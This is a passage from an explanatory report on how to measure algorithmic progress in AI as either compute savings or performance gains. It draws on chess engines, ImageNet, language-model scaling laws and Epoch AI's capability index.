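One change contributed substantially to the Stockfish result. Stockfish 12, released in 2020, was the first official version to evaluate positions with a small neural network, and *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) puts its advantage over Stockfish 11 at roughly 130 points. Developers had to train that network beforehand, and a match with equal clocks doesn't count the training compute, so the measured gain partly reflects work done before the game.

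Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, proposed experiments of this kind in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* and pointed out that a fair simulation of old hardware must match the old machine's memory as well as the thinking time. He recommended testing at several levels of compute and checking the results against a third engine, because a match between two programs can go wrong in many ways.

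Ratings collected without a fixed budget can't separate software gains from hardware gains nearly as well. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) follows chess programs from 1957 to 2019. They gained an average of 37.6 Elo points a year while their computing power grew by 38% a year, and each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more points. At that rate, compute would account for about 34 of the 37.6 points, leaving fewer than four for software. Yet the comparisons on equal hardware found software gains of 24 points a year for Crafty and 47 for Stockfish. Programs improved in the same years that computers became faster, so fitting a line through the ratings can count software gains as gains from compute.

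### Contests and speedruns

Rating lists for chess engines are in effect ongoing contests with a fixed compute budget. The Swedish Chess Computer Association has run one for decades. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, the association rates programs by playing them against one another on standard hardware. A new engine can join at any time, and its developers don't need to know in advance what rating would count as success.

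The BabyLM Challenge, held every year since 2023, ranks language models by their scores on a set of tests and limits their training text to 100 million words in its main track. It does not fix compute. In the 2024 round, the organisers found that entries using more training compute tended to score better, so some of the apparent gains from better methods may have come from longer training runs.

The NanoGPT speedrun instead fixes the score and measures compute savings in training time. Contestants train a language model until its loss on a fixed sample of web text falls to 3.28, and the fastest run on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips holds the record. Contestants cut the time from 45 minutes at the start in 2024 to under three minutes in 2025. Because the machine never changes, faster chips can't contribute to the record, but software that uses the chips more fully can. A 15-fold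 cut in time is therefore not necessarily a 15-fold cut in FLOP.

### How the units change the gain

A performance gain is measured in the units of the score, so how large it looks depends on which units are used. Karpathy's final network was 98.41% accurate, compared with 95.91% for the rebuilt original. That improvement can be reported as a gain of 2.5 percentage points in accuracy or as 61% fewer mistakes.

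The choice of unit can also change how two gains compare. Karpathy repeated part of the experiment with a training set of 50,000 images instead of 7,291. The old method then had an error of 2.74%, and the old network with the modern techniques had an error of 1.25%. The techniques reduced the error by 2.5 percentage points with the small training set but only 1.5 with the large one. They removed a similar share of the errors in both cases, 61% and 54%. Both units are valid, and they disagree because the scaling curve flattens.

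Elo avoids part of this problem because it has no maximum, but the size of a gap still depends on the opponents. The 631-point estimate for the two versions of Stockfish appears to come from matches between versions of the same program, while the 379-point estimate comes from games against many different engines. According to the post, testing an engine against other versions of itself inflates the difference. The compute needed to match the newer version also suggests that 631 is too high. Stockfish 3 gained about 63 points per doubling when its compute rose eightfold, and it needed five doublings to match Stockfish 13. At that rate, five doublings are worth about 315 points, much closer to 379 than to 631.

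A rating gain can be converted into an equivalent increase in speed to avoid the problem of units. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) does this for Stockfish by raising e to the power of the gain divided by about 143, so Stockfish 12's 130-point gain becomes a speedup by a factor of about 2.5. This formula implies that doubling the speed adds 99 points, well above the 63 that Stockfish 3 gained in the hardware test, so the conversion also depends on the test conditions. Researchers who report language-model capability gains in index points per year face the same problem with units.

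### How the budget changes the gain

The miniature Vision Transformer is an extreme example of a result that depends on the budget. More commonly, a new method is better at every budget, but its lead shrinks as compute grows. We can estimate how much it shrinks with the formula that Erdil and Besiroglu fitted to ImageNet results. The table gives the top-1 accuracy the formula predicts for methods from 2012 and 2021, both trained on the usual 1.28 million images.

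| Training compute | 2012 methods | 2021 methods | Performance gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's budget (4.7 × 10^17 FLOP) | 60.7% | 79.8% | 19.1 points |
| 1,000 times AlexNet's budget | 75.0% | 84.7% | 9.7 points |

Both rows cover the same nine years of research, but the gain in points is twice as large at the small budget. These gains are predictions from a fitted curve, not results of training runs, and Erdil and Besiroglu warn against using the formula far outside the range of their data.

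Because the gain depends on the budget, it is also hard to say how much of an improvement came from algorithms when compute grew at the same time. Moving from the top left of the table to the bottom right raises accuracy by 24 points. Methods account for 19 of those points if we improve them before adding compute, but only about 10 if we add compute first.

Erdil and Besiroglu deal with this by averaging over every possible order, a technique from game theory called the Shapley value. With the two factors in the table, the average for methods is 14.4 points, or 60% of the total. Their calculation adds a third factor, the amount of training data, so there are six possible orders. They attribute 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50 to algorithms, but only 25% of the improvement from ResNeXt-101, a 2016 design, to BiT-L, a later Google model trained on far more images. Averaging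 gives a single answer, but that answer still depends on the compute budgets at either end.

### Comparing methods where both have run

The main advantage of a fixed budget is that the researcher can choose one that the old method has already used, so nobody has to extend the old method's curve. In language modelling, checking the 22,000-fold improvement implied by Ho and colleagues' model would require enormous training runs of 2014 methods, whereas measuring the performance gain at a 2014 budget requires only a small run of the newer method, which costs very little on current hardware.

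Chess gives a simple example. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates how Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016, would play with the compute available in 1997, the year IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Its rating falls from about 3,400 under tournament conditions to about 3,000, still higher than any human player's has been. Testing the new program on the old budget only requires giving it less time and memory, not working out how a 1997 program would play on a modern computer.

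The advantage holds only for budgets within the old method's tested range. To measure how much better today's methods are at the compute budgets of today's largest systems, a researcher would again have to train an old method at a scale nobody has tried. Small budgets are easier to test, but methods designed for large systems may look worst there, as the miniature Vision Transformer did.

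## Converting one measure into the other when the curve flattens

The steepness of the scaling curves determines how much compute savings a given performance gain corresponds to. Where the curve is steep, a little extra compute can match a large gain in score, but where it is nearly flat, matching even a tiny gain takes a great deal of compute.

### Dividing the gain by the slope

Let P(x) be the old method's score, where x is ln C, the natural logarithm of training compute. At some budget the new method scores ΔP more than the old one. The old method can catch up if its developers multiply its compute by some factor S, which adds ln S to x. The factor has to satisfy

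P(x + ln S) = P(x) + ΔP

Over a short stretch, a smooth curve is close to a straight line. If k is the slope at x, in points of score per unit of ln C, then P(x + ln S) is roughly P(x) + k ln S. Subtracting P(x) from both sides leaves k ln S ≈ ΔP, or

ln S ≈ ΔP / k

The logarithm of the compute savings is roughly the performance gain divided by the slope of the scaling curve.

When the whole curve is a straight line, the rule is exact. Suppose the old method scores k ln C + b and the new one has the same slope but a greater height, b + Δb. The old method matches the new one when k ln(S × C) + b = k ln C + b + Δb, which gives

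S = exp(Δb / k)

In the first invented example, k is 3 / ln 2, or about 4.33, and the lead is six points, so the formula gives a saving of exp(6 / 4.33), or 4, as before. Counting doublings is usually easier than using natural logarithms. At three points per doubling, six points are worth two doublings, or a factor of 4.

In an example from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, a "compute multiplier" of two lets a developer reach 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million, or 60% for $50 million instead of $100 million. Ten times the spending adds 20 points, so a doubling adds about six if the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of spending. A developer who adopted the improvement and still spent $10 million would therefore score about 46% rather than 40%. Amodei also counts faster hardware as a source of such multipliers, so his figures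 don't isolate algorithms, but the conversion works the same way.

Davidson and colleagues define the compute-equivalent gain of a post-training enhancement by the compute budget at which a model without the enhancement would match the enhanced one, so the measure doesn't require a slope. They specify that each model should make the best use of its compute, since otherwise part of the apparent gain comes from a poor baseline. They caution that an enhancement worth five times the compute on one benchmark may be less useful overall than five times the compute. More compute tends to help with most tasks, while an enhancement such as learning to use a calculator helps with only a few.

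For loss, the slope changes as the model improves. Under the power law, where the reducible loss is A × C^(−a), the slope against ln C is a times the reducible loss, so it shrinks as the reducible loss does. Suppose a new method removes a share r of the reducible loss. The old method matches it when S^(−a) = 1 − r, so

S = (1 − r)^(−1/a)

With an exponent of 0.1, removing 5% of the reducible loss is worth 1.7 times the compute, and removing 20% is worth 9.3 times.

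The formula also shows that researchers sometimes have to detect very small changes in loss. Gundlach and colleagues found that switching to a newer activation function, SwiGLU, made training 1.17 times as efficient. With their measured exponent of 0.093, that gain corresponds to removing about 1.4% of the reducible loss. They measured it at a loss of 5.3, of which about 3.4 was reducible, so the loss would fall by about 0.05. In a much better model with a reducible loss of 0.5, the same gain would lower the loss by only 0.007.

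### A compute multiplier and a constant gain

Two idealised improvements show how flattening affects each measure. Suppose the old method's reducible loss is C^(−0.1), which is the loss curve from the earlier table with compute C in units of 10^20 FLOP. The first improvement is a tenfold compute multiplier, so the new method reaches with C the loss that the old one reaches with 10C. The second lowers the loss by 0.05 at every compute budget.

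| Training compute C | Old method's reducible loss | Tenfold multiplier: reduction in loss | Tenfold multiplier: compute savings | Constant reduction in loss | Constant reduction: compute savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.206 | 10 | 0.05 | 1.7 |
| 10^4 | 0.398 | 0.082 | 10 | 0.05 | 3.8 |
| 10^8 | 0.158 | 0.033 | 10 | 0.05 | 44 |

In the middle row, for example, the tenfold multiplier gives the new method the loss that the old method reaches at a budget of 10^5, which is 10^(−0.5), or 0.316. That is 0.082 below the old method's loss of 0.398 at the row's budget of 10^4. The constant reduction lowers the loss from 0.398 to 0.348. The old method needs a budget of 0.348^(−10), or about 3.8 × 10^4, to reach 0.348, which is 3.8 times the row's budget.

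The tenfold multiplier saves the developer nine tenths of the training compute at every budget, and it always removes 20.6% of the reducible loss. As models grow, they have less reducible loss left, so the same percentage is a smaller absolute reduction. Someone who followed only the loss might therefore conclude that the method becomes less useful.

The constant reduction always lowers the loss by 0.05, but the old method needs much more compute to match it in the bottom row, where 0.05 is 32% of the reducible loss, than in the top row, where it is 5%. Unlike a compute multiplier, the reduction can't hold at every budget. At a budget of about 10^13, the old method's reducible loss is 0.05, so the new method's would be zero, and the old method could not match it with any amount of compute. At larger budgets, the new method would have to predict text better than the best possible predictor.

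When the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, the two measures describe the same improvement. Multiplying compute by ten adds k ln 10 to the score at every budget, where k is the slope against ln(compute), so a constant tenfold saving gives a constant gain in score. One measure can stay constant while the other varies only if the curve bends.

The table gives the savings at the new method's score. For the constant reduction of 0.05, the next table also gives the savings at the old method's score and the gain divided by the slope at the starting budget.

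| Training compute C | Savings, matching the old score | Gain divided by slope | Savings, matching the new score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.63 | 1.65 | 1.67 |
| 10^4 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| 10^8 | 16 | 23 | 44 |

At C = 1 the three figures are nearly equal. At C = 10^8 the largest is nearly three times the smallest, because a reduction of 0.05 is a third of the remaining reducible loss and the slope changes a lot over that range. The rule is reliable when the gain is a small share of the reducible loss. For the tenfold multiplier, the rule gives savings of 7.8 at every budget instead of the correct 10.

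The choice of measure also affects which improvements count as scale-dependent. Here, the term means that an improvement's compute savings change with the budget. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a newsletter article from the research organisation Forethought, uses it for improvements that lower loss by more, relative to earlier algorithms, at larger amounts of compute. Taken literally, that definition excludes the constant loss reduction of 0.05, although its compute savings rise from 1.7-fold to 44-fold. Anyone claiming that most past improvements were scale-dependent therefore needs to specify whether they measured compute savings or loss reductions.

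### Relabelling the score

Many scores have several equivalent forms. For example, perplexity, a common score for language models, is e raised to the power of the loss. Either one determines the other, and both rank models in the same order. Compute savings are the same in both forms, but the size of a performance gain depends on which form is used.

Replacing every score p with g(p), where g is any strictly increasing function, leaves the compute savings at a fixed score unchanged. Suppose the old method scores P(C) with compute budget C. It passes the original threshold p when P(C) ≥ p, and the new threshold g(p) when g(P(C)) ≥ g(p). Because g is strictly increasing, these conditions hold for exactly the same budgets, so the least compute the old method needs stays the same. The same is true of the new method, and therefore of the ratio between them. For scores such as loss, where lower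 is better, the argument works with the inequalities reversed.

Relabelling the score with a function g changes the performance gain from Q(C) − P(C) to g(Q(C)) − g(P(C)), where Q is the new method's score. The two gains are equal at every budget only if g just adds a constant. For a small gain, relabelling multiplies both ΔP and k by the slope of g at that score, so the ratio ΔP / k stays the same and the conversion rule gives the same savings in any units.

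For example, two improvements might each lower a language model's loss by 0.1, one from 3.0 to 2.9 at 10^20 FLOP and the other from 2.6 to 2.5 at 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP. The last row uses the earlier table of the compute needed at each loss.

| Measure | Improvement at 10^20 FLOP | Improvement at 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in loss | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Fall in perplexity | 1.91 | 1.28 |
| Rise in the typical probability of the correct token | 0.52 points | 0.78 points |
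| Compute savings | 2.9-fold | 6.2-fold |

The two improvements are equal in loss, but the one at the smaller budget is larger in perplexity and the one at the larger budget is larger in probability. All three scales contain the same information about the models, and the test results can't show which scale is right. The compute savings are 2.9-fold and 6.2-fold on all three.

The scale is also a choice in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, where Ho and colleagues combine results from many tests into one capability score. They model accuracy on each test as an S-shaped function of capability. On a test whose steepness is set to one, an extra unit of capability raises accuracy from 50% to 73% in the middle of the curve but only from 95% to 98% near the top. The data don't determine the size of the unit either, because doubling every capability and adjusting the rest of the formula fits equally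 well. They therefore fix the unit by setting the steepness of one test, WinoGrande, to one. Halving the unit would double both Δb and k and leave exp(Δb / k) unchanged.

The most thorough relabelling uses compute as the score. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, studied programs that learn games by trial and error. One of their games, StarPilot, is a shooter that awards one point for each enemy destroyed and ten for reaching the end of a level. A program must be able to aim and dodge to some extent before it can average five or ten points, but it needs little more skill to average 15 or 20, so its learning curve is irregular for reasons that have little to do with the method. Hilton and colleagues replaced each game score with its "intrinsic performance", the least compute with which any model in a family of different sizes reached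 that score. By this definition, a model that makes the best use of its compute has an intrinsic performance equal to its training compute.

If an old method's models supply this scale, and the score is the logarithm of intrinsic performance, the slope k is exactly one. The performance gain then equals the logarithm of the compute savings. But the scale ends at the best score any model in the family has reached. Hilton and colleagues note that they can't extrapolate to higher scores without some other measure that follows a regular curve.

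Relabelling a single score leaves the compute savings unchanged, but changing the weights in an average of several tests creates a new score, which can reverse the order of two models and so change the savings. Ho and colleagues acknowledge a case of this in their capability scale, where splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double the weight of its questions, even though the models and questions stay the same.

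### Plotting the logarithm of reducible loss

Redefining the score can remove the disagreement between the two measures over the tenfold multiplier. Let the score be −ln L, where L is the reducible loss, so that higher is better. Since L is C^(−0.1) for the old method, its score is 0.1 × ln C, which is a straight line with a slope of 0.1 when plotted against ln C. The tenfold multiplier raises the score by 0.1 × ln 10, or 0.230, at every budget, so the performance gain is now constant, like the compute savings.

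On this scale, the constant reduction of 0.05 gives gains of 0.051, 0.134 and 0.379 at the three budgets, so its gains grow along with the savings. Both measures now show that the multiplier is equally valuable at every budget and that the constant reduction becomes more valuable as the budget grows. They gave different results for both on the ordinary loss scale, although the models were the same, so the difference came from the choice of vertical axis.

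Researchers can sometimes find a scale like this in practice. In CoinRun, another game that Hilton and colleagues studied, a program either collects a coin or fails. The ratio of failures to successes fell as a power of intrinsic performance, with an exponent of 0.40 in the game's easy mode. At that rate, ten times the compute divides the ratio by 2.5, which raises a 67% success rate to 83% and a 91% success rate to 96%. The second gain is smaller in percentage points, but the logarithm of the ratio changes by the same amount in both cases.

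Hilton and colleagues measured performance in Dota 2 with TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo. The rating followed the expected line at first but departed from it among the strongest programs. They suspect that the models they trained had a maximum attainable rating, much as a language model has an irreducible loss. So a scale that makes a curve straight over the tested range may not keep it straight at higher scores.

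The logarithmic scale isn't neutral either. On this scale, a fall in reducible loss from 0.2 to 0.1 counts the same as a fall from 1.0 to 0.5, but whether the two are equally useful depends on what people do with the models. The size of a gain also depends on the value used for the irreducible loss. A fall in total loss from 2.5 to 2.4 is a gain of 0.13 on the logarithmic scale if the irreducible loss is 1.7, and 0.22 if it is 2.0.

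The irreducible loss doesn't affect compute savings read directly from training runs, only those estimated from a fitted curve outside the tested range. Even there, its effect may be modest. Gundlach and colleagues repeated their fits with irreducible losses from 1.6 to 2.2 and found that the choice affected their total savings much less than the scaling exponent did.

### Small slopes and large errors

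Converting a performance gain into compute savings means dividing by the slope of the curve and then taking an exponential. When the slope is small, both steps magnify any error in the slope. The table shows the savings for a gain of 0.3 on a straight-line curve, with the slope measured correctly and with it measured 0.03 too high or too low.

| Correct slope k | Savings if the estimate is 0.03 too high | Savings with the correct slope | Savings if the estimate is 0.03 too low |
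|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.61 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| 0.30 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 0.15 | 5.3 | 7.4 | 12 |
| 0.08 | 15 | 43 | 403 |

An error in the slope that hardly matters on a steep curve changes the estimated savings nearly tenfold on a flat one. Underestimating the slope also distorts the savings more than overestimating it. In the last row, an underestimate multiplies the savings by more than nine, while an overestimate divides them by less than three. Averaging the savings from several uncertain slopes will therefore tend to overstate them. Averaging the logarithms of the savings reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

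The problem is worse when the researcher also uses the slope to estimate the gain, as happens when a study has only finished models from different years. Suppose the best score rises by six points in a year while the compute behind it quadruples. If each doubling of compute adds two points, compute explains four of the six. Better methods explain the other two, which equal one doubling, so the savings are twofold. If each doubling adds only one point, compute explains two points and methods explain four, which equal four doublings, so the savings are 16-fold. Halving the slope raises both the gain credited to methods and the compute equivalent of each point. This is why the yearly savings in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* range from fourfold to 20-fold, although the slopes behind them range only from 0.20 down to 0.12.

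Exponents for loss cause the same trouble. Gundlach and colleagues measured 0.093 for their Transformers and quote 0.154 from the study that introduced the Chinchilla rule, which used different text and split it into tokens differently. A new method that removes 20% of the reducible loss is worth 11 times the compute with an exponent of 0.093 and 4.3 times with 0.154. The statistical error in the smaller exponent is at most 0.001, but a close fit does little to make the conversion reliable. Gundlach and colleagues expect more of the uncertainty to come from how well they tuned the models, the choice of data and the assumed irreducible loss.

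Estimates of the Transformer's value depend on an even smaller exponent. In a study of 231 language models, Ho and colleagues found that the Transformer removes about 4.6% of the reducible loss (95% interval 3.0% to 7.0%), which they convert to a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2 (interval 3.3 to 45.7). With an exponent of 0.1, the same cut would be worth only 1.6 times the compute. A gain of 7.2 implies an exponent of about 0.024. This is broadly consistent with their fitted formula, whose exponents of 0.079 for parameters and 0.029 for data combine to about 0.02 for compute.

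The exponent is small partly because the formula has no term for irreducible loss. It treats the whole loss as removable, and extra compute removes a much smaller share of the whole than of the reducible part. A 4.6% cut in the whole loss therefore takes more compute than a 4.6% cut in the reducible part, so the figure of 7.2 is not necessarily too high. But it can't be combined with an exponent from another study. The conversion also magnifies uncertainty. The largest plausible cut in loss is just over twice the smallest, while the largest plausible compute saving is 14 times the smallest.

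Two conversion methods that use the same fitted curve share its errors. Ho and colleagues checked their halving time by calculating how much a doubling of compute lowers the loss in their fitted formula, then finding how long algorithmic progress takes to lower it by the same amount. This gave 8.6 months, against 8.4 from dividing the coefficients directly. The agreement confirms the arithmetic, but an error in the fitted exponents would affect both numbers.

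Converting savings into a performance gain is much less sensitive to errors in the slope, because it means multiplying by the slope. A fourfold saving on a curve with a slope of 0.08 is a gain of 0.11, and an error of 0.03 in the slope changes the gain only to 0.07 or 0.15. The same error changed the savings in the last row of the table from 43-fold to 15-fold or 403-fold. A researcher who has measured savings can therefore estimate the gain fairly well from a rough slope, but one who has measured only the gain needs an accurate slope, or a larger training run of the old method, to estimate the savings.

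## Both measures applied to the same language models

Testing the conversion on real systems requires both measures from the same data, which Ho and colleagues provide in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). They estimate that better methods cut the training compute needed for a given capability about sixfold each year. At fixed compute, the same progress adds about 0.3 units a year to their capability score.

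### Putting 179 models on one scale

A benchmark, or standard test, can't distinguish between early language models if it is so hard that they all score near zero, or between recent ones if it is so easy that they all score near 100%. Few benchmarks stay useful for more than a year or two, so Ho and colleagues combined 38 of them. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models, an average of about seven per model, and excluded any model with scores on three or fewer of the benchmarks.

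They give each model one number, its capability C, and each benchmark two numbers, a difficulty D and a steepness α:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is again the logistic function, so a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Suppose two tests both have a steepness of one. Model A takes only the easy test and scores 73%. Model B takes only the hard test and also scores 73%. Model C takes both and scores 88% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one, so the hard test is two units more difficult. Model B is therefore two units more capable than model A, although they never took the same test.

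No set of capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses reproduces real scores exactly, so a computer searches for the values that come closest to all 1,324 scores at once. The search uses neither training compute nor release dates, so if capability turns out to rise with compute, that is not because the scoring method assumed it.

Zero on the scale is the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65. To interpret these numbers, Ho and colleagues compared them with time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a set success rate. The logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly linearly with capability, and an extra 0.3 units corresponds to a horizon about three times as long. Ho and colleagues describe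 this conversion as fairly speculative.

### From capability scores to a yearly rate

The straight line from the start of this subject is capability = k × ln(training compute) + b. Better methods raise b, and the paper assumes that they leave k unchanged. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes that one developer had trained with the same recipe. Fitting a line to models of all ages would attribute to compute some of the improvement that came from methods, as with the chess ratings. Three families had enough data, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, so doubling the compute adds 0.12 units of capability and multiplying it by ten adds 0.39.

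Once k is known, b is whatever compute doesn't explain. For models at the capability frontier, excluding distilled ones, Ho and colleagues found that b rose by 0.297 units a year.

That number is the performance gain at fixed compute. The conversion rule turns it into compute savings of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 5.9, which the paper rounds to six.

A gain of 0.3 units is about the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), so methods account for a little over half of the progress. Because the lines are straight and parallel, the split is the same whether we add the methods or the compute first, unlike for ImageNet. The other 0.25 units would require training compute to grow about 4.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the actual growth for frontier language models at fivefold a year since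 2020. The match is reassuring, but both figures rely on Epoch AI's compute estimates.

### What the three LLaMA families imply

Ho and colleagues give ranges of 1 to 50 times for the yearly savings and about 0.1 to 0.5 units for the yearly gain. Most of the spread in the savings comes from k. The table shows the results using the slope from each family in turn, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Family used for the slope | k | Yearly gain at fixed compute (units) | Yearly compute savings |
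|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.48) | 5× (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 (0.05 to 0.47) | 4× (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 (0.24 to 0.49) | 20× (7 to 50) |

The gain in the last row is about one and a half times the gain in the middle row, but the savings are five times as large. A smaller k raises both the gain credited to methods and the compute equivalent to each unit of gain. With LLaMA 2's figures, raising only the gain to 0.40 would increase the savings from 3.7-fold to 7.4-fold, and lowering only the slope to 0.12 would increase them to 8.7-fold. Making both changes would increase them to 28-fold.

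The published figure is 20 rather than 28 because of rounding. Values of k and the gain that round to 0.12 and 0.40 give savings of about 24-fold to 34-fold, and the paper seems to report savings to one significant figure. A difference in the third decimal place of k can change the savings figure by several units, and four models are too few to measure k that precisely.

The intervals are also narrower than they should be because they leave out the uncertainty in k. They reflect how steadily b rises over time once k is fixed, and the savings intervals come from dividing the ends of the gain's interval by that same k.

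Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result because 20-fold is well above the central estimates of earlier studies. Distillation could have lowered k by making the small models unusually good for their compute, but as far as they know, Meta didn't distil the smaller LLaMA 3.1 models. They couldn't explain the low k and had no strong reason to exclude LLaMA 3.1, so they kept it. Without it, the average k would be 0.19 and the compute savings would be between four-fold and five-fold.

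### Other ways to estimate the slope

The paper repeats the calculation with different choices about the slope.

| Source of the slope | k | Yearly gain (units) | Yearly compute savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three LLaMA families | 0.168 | 0.30 | 6× |
| Four families, with distilled models included | 0.16 | 0.3 | 5× |
| One line through all models with known compute | 0.22 | 0.21 | 2.7× |
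| One regression on compute and release date | about 0.12 | 0.37 | 20× |

Including distilled models, which brought in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, barely changed the result. The single line through all models has the fault described above, so its slope is too steep and the savings estimated from it are probably too low.

The regression in the last row is meant to correct for this by giving release date its own coefficient. The paper doesn't state the resulting slope, but a gain of 0.37 and savings of 20-fold imply about 0.12. Including release date therefore nearly halves the slope. Compute and release date rise together so closely that the regression has little basis for separating their effects, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge.

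Across the four rows, the performance gain varies by less than a factor of two, while the compute savings vary by more than a factor of seven. The gain is therefore the better choice for a reader who wants a number that changes little with the method.

The estimated savings depend on the choice of models as well as the slope. The main estimate uses models that set a record for capability, some of which did so by using a great deal of compute. Ho and colleagues also tracked the models with the highest b at each date, which perform best for the compute they use. These models give higher savings of about ninefold a year, with estimates from 3 to 40.

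### Direct comparisons without a slope

As a check, Ho and colleagues measured both quantities from individual models, without using k at all.

To measure compute savings, they took bands of capability 0.3 units wide, such as 0.8 to 1.1. In each band, they found the first model with known training compute, then each later model that used less compute than any before it. If at least three models qualified, they fitted a line to the falling compute. Ten bands produced estimates, which ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. The two highest, 300 and 400, come from neighbouring bands that overlap for two thirds of their width, so they may well reflect the same few models.

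To measure performance gains, they fixed a compute budget and took models within a factor of √2 of it. They started with a model that was at the frontier when it was released, then fitted a line to the rising capability of the best later models at that budget. Their estimates for 19 budgets ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4.

If k is 0.168, each gain should correspond to a particular saving. The two sets of results allow a test.

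| | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings measured directly | 2× | 10× | 400× |
| Gain measured directly (units) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Savings that the gain implies at k = 0.168 | 1.8× | 11× | 14,000× |

The medians agree well. Converted to a gain, a tenfold saving is 0.39 units. The agreement is less precise than it looks, because a gain that rounds to 0.4 could imply savings of 8-fold to 15-fold. It is still evidence about the slope, since neither median depends on k. A slope of 0.12, as in LLaMA 3.1, would turn the median gain into 28-fold savings, much further from the direct median.

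The highest values of the two measures don't agree at all, and we shouldn't expect them to. The largest performance gain comes from seven unusual models trained with about 10^23 FLOP, and the last step in converting that gain to a compute saving is an exponential, which makes the saving implausibly large.

Both medians are higher than the main estimates of sixfold and 0.3 units, probably because the direct method keeps only record-setting models in each band, which makes it more like the ninefold estimate for the most efficient models.

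The direct savings are noisy partly because the capability bands are wide. Two models at opposite ends of a band differ by 0.3 units, which at k = 0.168 corresponds to a factor of six in compute, or a year of progress on the main estimate. The compute bands are much narrower, spanning a factor of two in compute, which corresponds to only 0.12 units.

Ho and colleagues give an extreme example of what can go wrong. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 used about five times less training compute for similar performance. If that saving is treated as one month of progress, it compounds to a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, per year. But the comparison measures how the two companies' methods and priorities differed at the same moment.

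The same pair gives an equally wrong performance gain. GPT-5 scores 0.14 units above Grok 4, and adjusting for its smaller compute budget adds another 0.27, so it would lead by 0.41 at equal compute. At that rate, the gain over a year would be nearly five units, about 16 times the main estimate and almost four times the distance from Claude 2 to GPT-5. That is also implausible, but the error is easier to miss because the number is less extreme than 244 million.

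### Estimates from 2026

In February 2026 Anson Ho, the first author of the Rosetta Stone paper, wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that his best guess was compute savings of about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. This covers all training compute, including training after the main run, which earlier estimates mostly left out. He described the guess as a personal judgement that might change from day to day. At k = 0.168 it corresponds to a gain of 0.39 units a year, with a range of 0.12 to 0.66. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of its work on the subject, includes no newer yearly rate through September 2026.

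The newsletter also compares two models trained with about the same amount of compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, does much better than GPT-3, from 2020, on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Ho uses the relation between compute and MMLU scores among other GPT models to convert the difference into compute savings of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. That is lower than his overall guess, though it is based on one pair of models and one exam.

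MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher figure. Like the direct check, it fits lines to the least compute that reached each capability level. It uses Epoch AI's compute estimates with a different capability index, from the firm Artificial Analysis. A commenter objected that the result depends mainly on LLaMA 3.1's largest model and Grok 3, which many people believe used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so any competent later model appears to save a great deal. This is the same problem as with Grok 4, and it affects any method that measures savings from the first model to reach a capability level.

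Epoch AI still updates the capability scale as a public index, and we can use its latest trend to make a rough estimate. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Based on the paper's scores for the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and for GPT-5, one unit on the paper's scale equals 24 to 29 index points. The best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, or 0.5 to 0.6 units. If compute grew fivefold a year over that period, that growth accounts for 0.27 units a year and better methods account for the remaining 0.2 to 0.3, which implies compute savings of about 3-fold to 7-fold a year. But Ho noted in February that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If compute hadn't grown at all, the savings would be 17-fold to 33-fold a year. The conversion is approximate because Epoch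 AI's *Methodology* now describes a different statistical fit from the paper's.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds that published estimates of compute savings differ by an order of magnitude across sources.

### The assumption of straight, parallel lines

All of the paper's conversions assume that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge may not be true. If the line flattens at large budgets, a slope measured on the LLaMA models is too steep for the largest systems, so the formula underestimates their compute savings.

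They also acknowledge that new methods might change k. The three families already have slopes between 0.12 and 0.20, and the newest family has the lowest. The differences could be noise, since each family has only four models, or the recipes could respond differently to compute, in which case no single k applies to all of them.

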